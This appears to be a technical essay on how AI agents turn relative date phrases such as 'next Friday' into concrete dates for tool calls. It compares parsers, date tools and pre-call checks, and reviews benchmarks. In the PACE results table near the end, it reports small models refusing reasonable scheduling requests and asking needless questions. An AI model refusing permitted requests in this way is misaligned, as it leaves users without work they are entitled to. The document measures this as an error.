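Sonnet 5.5 answered correctly when it could use the solver. Its original mistake was in relating the dates, not adding them, so writing out each condition may have helped it interpret the question as well as compute the answer. More capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered correctly without the solver, but took longer and cost more. This was a single question, and much harder than working out "next Friday".

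## The case for and against a separate normalization step before tool calls

A developer can let the model write a date straight into a tool call or add a normalization layer, a component outside the model's own text that produces or checks the date before the tool runs. The argument for adding one has four premises:

1. A wrong date in an action is costly and hard to notice.
2. Models get dates wrong often enough to matter.
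3. A separate step removes more errors than it adds.
4. The step costs little.

The first premise is true of some actions and not others. Booking a non-refundable flight for the wrong Friday costs the user the fare, while a reminder that arrives a week early is a brief distraction. Whether the user notices the error depends on the interface. In the Android version of Todoist, a to-do list app, someone who types a phrase into the scheduler sees the day and month it produces before confirming. If an agent sends the same phrase in the background, the user doesn't see the date before it is set.

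The second premise depends on the model. Date errors must have been rare in Claude Fable 5's WorkBench results, but small models do far worse. This matters for the third premise too. Let p be the share of requests that the agent dates wrongly without the layer, r the share of those errors that the layer corrects, and a the share of correct dates that the layer spoils. The layer reduces the number of wrong dates only if

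p × r > (1 − p) × a.

Suppose the normalization step corrects half of the agent's errors. If the agent gets 20% of dates wrong, the step helps as long as it makes fewer than 12.5% of the correct dates wrong. If the agent gets 2% wrong, that limit falls to about 1%. The step therefore has to be more accurate as the model improves, and a developer who upgrades the model but keeps an old parser could end up with more wrong dates than with no parser.

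### Rules before the model

The most direct test of the third premise comes from research on agent memory. In *ContextFact*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had models turn long conversations into notes and then answer questions from the notes. They compared three ways of handling phrases such as "last week": giving the model no instructions about converting them, telling the model to add the dates itself, and having a rule-based program add the dates before the model read the conversation. The table gives the percentage of 321 questions about time that each model answered correctly.

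| Who converts the phrases | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| The model | 81.9 | 84.7 |
| Rules, before the model reads the text | 85.7 | 88.5 |

With each model, using rules to convert time expressions led to 12 more correct answers than having the model convert them. A difference of 12 could be partly luck, but it appeared with both models, and the researchers found mistakes in the notes that help explain it. A correctly written rule can't make these mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini converted "next month" to August in a conversation on 14 August 2023, and Qwen converted "last week" to 27 August 2022 in a conversation on 3 August 2023.

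The program kept the original words beside each date and left vague phrases alone, and the model could correct a date if the conversation contradicted it. These precautions probably prevented some of the harm that rules can do. But the program always read "next" plus a weekday as the nearest such day to come, so a user who said "next Friday" on 9 December and meant the 18th would get a note with the 11th. The test measured answers about past conversations, not bookings, so it can't show how often this rule would put an event on the wrong day.

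The fourth premise is well supported here, because the rules are ordinary code and the notes the models read to answer each question grew by only 6% with Qwen and 9% with GPT-4.1-mini.

A separate step can also use a language model instead of rules. The planning system in *QueryGraph* (2026) does this, giving the model today's date and a page of instructions. In its examples for 15 February 2026, "last month" becomes the range 01/2026 to 02/2026, and "past 3 months" becomes 12/2025 to 02/2026. These examples are inconsistent, because "last month" covers two months if a range includes its final month, and "past 3 months" covers only two if it doesn't. A model that followed both would get one kind of phrase wrong every time. Separating the step therefore doesn't ensure accuracy, and the gain that Huang and colleagues measured came from replacing the model's calculation with rules.

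### Five places for the step

The errors that a layer can catch depend on where it sits.

| Placement | Catches | Misses | Can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parser reads the user's words before the model does | Arithmetic errors; anchor errors, if it has the user's local time | Encoding and application errors | Interpretation errors; anchor errors with phrases such as "the following day" |
| The model may call a date tool | Arithmetic errors, and anchor errors if the tool knows the user's time, but only when the model calls it | Interpretation, encoding and application errors | Interpretation errors, if the model misunderstands the tool's defaults |
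| The model must call a date tool | The same errors, on every request; encoding errors too, if the result goes straight to the booking tool | Interpretation and application errors | Interpretation errors, if the phrase doesn't fit the tool's options |
| The booking tool accepts "next Friday" and resolves it | Arithmetic and encoding errors; anchor errors with "tomorrow" | Application errors | Interpretation errors; anchor errors, if the call is late or the phrase is anaphoric |
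| A program checks the date after the model writes it | Some arithmetic, anchor and encoding errors | Most interpretation errors; application errors | No new wrong dates, but it can reject correct ones |

A parser that runs first can use only the words of the request. For the user with a flight on 4 January who wants a hired car "the following day", it would count from today and give 10 December. It can also mistake other words for dates. Todoist warns that it treats "monthly" in "Create monthly report" as a date unless the user clicks the word to undo this, which an agent's user can't do.

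An optional tool helps only if the model calls it. In tests by Su and colleagues, four of the five models usually called the clock, but they did so in only 30 of 168 cases when the user's message already gave the date. Skipping the clock is sensible in those cases, but skipping a date calculator would be riskier, because a model that already has today's date may work out "next Friday" unaided. The fifth model hardly ever called the clock, so a developer can't assume that a model will use a tool just because it is available.

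A developer could make the date tool compulsory by having the booking tool accept only identifiers that the date tool has issued. The date tool would return, for example, "d17: Friday 11 December 2026, 17:00, Los Angeles", and the model would book with "d17". Since the model never writes the timestamp, it can't put a Z at the end or use the summer offset. The drawback is an extra call, even when the user has said "11 December at 5 pm".

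### Tools that accept "next Friday"

Several real services resolve the phrase themselves. Google's calendar interface has a quickAdd method that creates an event from a line of text. Slack's *reminders.add method* takes a Unix timestamp, a number of seconds or a phrase such as "every Thursday". (Slack began retiring its reminder methods in March 2023, so this one is useful as an example of a design but not as a tool.)

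Home Assistant's *todoist.new task*, an action in a home automation program, accepts either a phrase or an exact date, but not both. The exact date must be in UTC, in a format that has no place for an offset. For 5 pm on 11 December in Los Angeles, the correct value is 2026-12-12 01:00. A model that wrote 2026-12-11 17:00 would set the task for 9 am, and the value would not look wrong. Sending the phrase avoids this error.

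A service may also have more information about the user than the model does. Todoist stores each user's time zone, the first day of their week, the day they mean by "next week" and the day their weekend starts. A model that receives only the message has none of these settings.

But the service applies its own reading of the phrase. On Wednesday 9 December, Todoist resolves "Friday" to the 11th and "next Friday" to the 18th. If the agent shortened "next Friday" to "Friday" in the tool call, the task would be due a week early. The help page also gives two rules that conflict at weekends. Under the first, "next Friday" is the second Friday to occur. Under the second, "next" means the coming one if the weekday has already passed this week. On Saturday 12 December, the first rule gives the 25th and the second gives the 18th, so a developer couldn't predict the date from the help page.

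Services also fill in missing details without asking. According to Slack's *Set a reminder*, a reminder without a time of day arrives at 9:00 am. The reminders.add method returns an error when the timing is unclear, but Slack's examples of phrases that work include "next week", which names no day. The error covers phrases that the software can't parse, which are far fewer than those it might misread.

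The service can also choose the wrong day if the call is delayed. Suppose that at 23:55 on Wednesday a user asks for an event "tomorrow", and the agent waits for the user's approval until 00:05 on Thursday. A service that counts from the time of the call will choose Friday instead of Thursday. quickAdd takes the text of the event but no reference date, so the agent can't tell the service to count from Wednesday. The agent would have to convert "tomorrow" to "10 December" first, which the service was supposed to do.

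Most of these mistakes are visible in the service's response. Glama's *Natural Language Due Date Support for Reminders*, the notes for an agent tool built on Todoist, warns that the service may interpret a phrase unexpectedly and advises checking the due date it returns. An agent that did this would use the service's knowledge of the user and still check the result, but only after creating the task. This is fine for a reminder, which the agent can delete, but checking the date of a flight after booking it is too late.

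### Checking the call before it runs

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) built *interwhen*, a system that uses small programs to check a model's work while it is in progress. Most checks run alongside the model and interrupt it only if they find a problem, so they add almost no delay otherwise. Calls that change data must wait for the checks to finish. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again. The system stops if the errors continue after five corrections.

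Qwen3-30B's completion rate on a set of telecom support tasks rose from 32% to 87%. The programs enforced a company's rules rather than checking dates, so this shows that blocking and correcting calls can work very well, but it doesn't measure how many wrong dates would be stopped. The system also depends on having the right values to check. Extracting them from the model's reasoning takes another model call, which can go wrong, but a program can read a tool call's arguments directly, so dates in calls are among the easier things to check.

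Each program returns one of three results: the rule is satisfied, the rule is broken, or there isn't enough information yet. A date checker needs the third result for "next Friday" because the phrase has two valid readings.

### Context, ambiguity and strong models

The lack of context is a good reason not to rely on a parser that runs before the model, but a weaker objection to a date tool that the model calls later, because the model can supply the anchor. For the hired car, it would send 4 January and "plus one day". Wan and colleagues describe an optional step in SodaMem that tries to date a phrase using the time of the message and the surrounding context, and marks the phrase as unresolved if it can't.

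A second objection is that a parser turns an ambiguous phrase into a confident date. Once "next Friday" has become 2026-12-11, the model has no sign that there was any doubt. *QueryGraph* goes further and forbids ambiguous output altogether. That may suit a database search, which needs some date range to run, but a booking tool would do better with a result like this:

```
phrase:      next Friday
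candidates:  2026-12-11, 2026-12-18
status:      ambiguous
```

The model could then use the conversation to choose, or ask the user. This simple change largely answers the objection.

The third objection is that strong models don't need a parser. Four of the five models that Su and colleagues tested made almost no mistakes with explicit dates, even when they had to count 30 days. A parser would have few such errors to correct in these models, and it would add its own fixed reading of "next Friday". By the inequality above, it could easily do more harm than good.

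This seems right about parsers, but other kinds of layer can still be useful. A model can't correct an anchor error by calculation if its only clock is wrong, and a wrong offset is easy to prevent. Some of the models with almost perfect date arithmetic also gave advice about appointments that had passed. They stopped when a program stated whether the date was past or future. For a leading model, the useful parts of the layer are an accurate clock, a named time zone and a check on the final call. A small model also needs the date calculator.

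### Cheap checks on the Los Angeles request

The user in Los Angeles now wants a table instead of a reminder. At 17:30 on Wednesday 9 December, they ask the agent to book one for "next Friday at 5 pm" and mean the 11th. The booking tool could require these arguments:

```
weekday:    Friday
date:       2026-12-11
time:       17:00
time_zone:  America/Los_Angeles
```

If the model names the time zone, software can look up the offset, so the model can't use the summer offset by mistake. Google requires a named time zone for recurring calendar events, whose offset may change during the year.

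The tool can then reject a call if the weekday doesn't match the date or the time is in the past, and repeat the full date to the user before booking. The table shows what each check does with seven wrong calls. In the last call, the user asked for "tomorrow" instead of "next Friday".

| Wrong call | Error | Weekday check | Past-date check | Full date repeated to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 12 December 2026 | Arithmetic | Rejects | Accepts | Shows the error |
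| Friday, 18 December 2026 | Interpretation | Accepts | Accepts | Shows the error |
| Friday, 4 December 2026 | Interpretation | Accepts | Rejects | Shows the error |
| Friday, 15 December 2023 | Anchor (the model assumed it was 2023) | Accepts | Rejects | Shows the error |
| Friday, 11 December 2027 | Encoding (wrong year) | Rejects | Accepts | Shows the error if it includes the year or the true weekday |
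| Friday, 11 December 2026, 17:00 in UTC | Encoding | Accepts | Accepts | Shows the error if it uses local time |
| Friday, 11 December 2026, for "tomorrow" | Anchor (counted from the UTC date) | Accepts | Accepts | Shows the error |

The weekday check finds any date error that isn't a whole number of weeks, if the weekday comes from the user's words. If a program fills in the weekday from the date, the two always match and the check finds nothing. The check is also weak when the user hasn't named a day. For "tomorrow", the model has to work out both the weekday and the date, and a wrong anchor date shifts both, so they still match.

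The past-date check should compare exact moments, not dates. At 17:30 on Wednesday in Los Angeles, a UTC server's date is already Thursday the 10th, so a program that compared dates would reject a table booking for 8 pm that evening as being in the past. The check also has to be off for searches and records of past events.

Only repeating the date to the user can reveal all seven errors, and it works only if the user reads it. The text should come from the values in the call, converted to local time, rather than from the model's account of what it did. A model that wrote 17:00 in UTC when the user meant 5 pm local time will presumably report that it booked 5 pm. "Friday 18 December, nine days from now" is better than the date alone, because a user who doesn't have the calendar in mind may still notice that nine days is too long.

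None of these checks would catch an application error, because the booking itself can be correct in every detail.

### When to ask the user

The agent should ask a question when the expected harm from guessing is greater than the burden of asking. This is true when p × C > q, where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, C is the harm from acting on a wrong date, and q is the burden of asking.

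YouGov's survey gives a rough value of p for "next weekend" said early in the week. Among Britons who used the phrase for one of the two weekends, about 29% meant the later one. If answering a question takes ten seconds, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would waste more than about 34 seconds of the user's time (10 ÷ 0.29), which is true of nearly any booking. For a clear phrase that the agent gets wrong 1% of the time, the threshold rises to about 17 minutes. A mistake in booking a non-refundable flight would easily exceed that, but a mistake in setting a reminder to buy milk wouldn't.

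If the user can undo the action, the agent can often act without asking first and state the full date in a confirmation. The user then has almost nothing to do if the date is right, and can correct a wrong date in one message if they read the confirmation.

The agent also has to notice when a phrase is ambiguous, and a program can help by calculating the date under each common rule for interpreting it. If the dates differ, the agent has a reason to ask which one the user meant. If they match, as they do for "next Friday" said on a Friday, a question would waste the user's time.

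A clarifying question should name the dates, such as "Friday the 11th or Friday the 18th?" Asking "Do you mean next Friday?" doesn't help, because the user and the agent may still have different dates in mind. The agent could also save the answer so that it doesn't ask the same user every week. Todoist already lets users choose what "next week" and "weekend" mean, although it lists no such setting for "next Friday".

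### When the date is right but the booking is wrong

Even if the agent resolves "Friday" to the right date, the user may not be free. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests whether assistants notice such hidden conflicts. Its 3,249 synthetic requests all look ordinary, but about half conflict with something in a store of roughly 2,000 facts about the user. In one, the user wants to register for an exam at 19:00, but a workshop ends at 18:10, the user has to collect identity documents from a hotel by 18:30, and the exam centre is 45 minutes away. On average, a request depends on four such facts.

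The researchers gave each model only the relevant facts, all the facts, or the facts found by PACEMAKER, a search system they designed to look for reasons a request might fail. The table shows the percentage of decisions the models got wrong.

| Model | Facts supplied | Missed a conflict | Refused a reasonable request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Relevant only | 20.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | All | 35.1 | 3.8 |
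| GPT-5.4-mini | PACEMAKER | 34.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Relevant only | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | All | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | PACEMAKER | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Relevant only | 18.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | All | 55.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | PACEMAKER | 38.9 | 7.9 |

PACEMAKER helped the smallest model most. With the other two models, it was only slightly better than supplying everything. It requires four extra model calls for each request, and its search took about 7.5 seconds per request in an overhead test with Qwen3-4B. This kind of check therefore takes much more time and computation than comparing a weekday with a date.

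Gemini missed about half as many conflicts as GPT-5.4-mini but refused far more reasonable requests. Which is better depends on how common conflicts are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 real requests contain a conflict, and the agent asks the user about a suspected conflict instead of refusing. Given all the facts, Gemini would find 41 of the 50 and ask about 171 requests that were fine. GPT-5.4-mini would find 32 and ask about 36 that were fine. Gemini's users would have to answer about four needless questions for every useful one and would probably stop reading them carefully, but they also need to read the repeated dates. All three models are small, and stronger ones may well find more conflicts and ask fewer needless questions.

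Requests that depended on time had the lowest scores with every model. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the number of connected facts, but errors in the answer key may also contribute. In a published example, the user wants a ride at 6:30 am to a workout on the beach, a stop at home, and then a ride to an audition at 11:00. The workout takes 90 minutes, the trip home 20, changing and coffee 25, and the drive to the audition 40, for a total of 175 minutes. The user would arrive at 9:25 plus the length of the first ride, which the example doesn't give. But the key marks this schedule as impossible, so a model that added correctly would be marked wrong. When people reviewed 60 of the conflicts, they disagreed with the key on about seven.

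The requests contain "tomorrow", while the stored facts have dates such as 2025-01-12. An assistant that resolved "tomorrow" to the wrong day would check that day for conflicts and probably find none, so the date has to be right before the conflict check can work. The check can also help with an ambiguous date. If the agent is about to book "next Friday at 5 pm" for the 18th and finds that the user has a flight then, it should ask whether they meant the 11th before reporting a clash.
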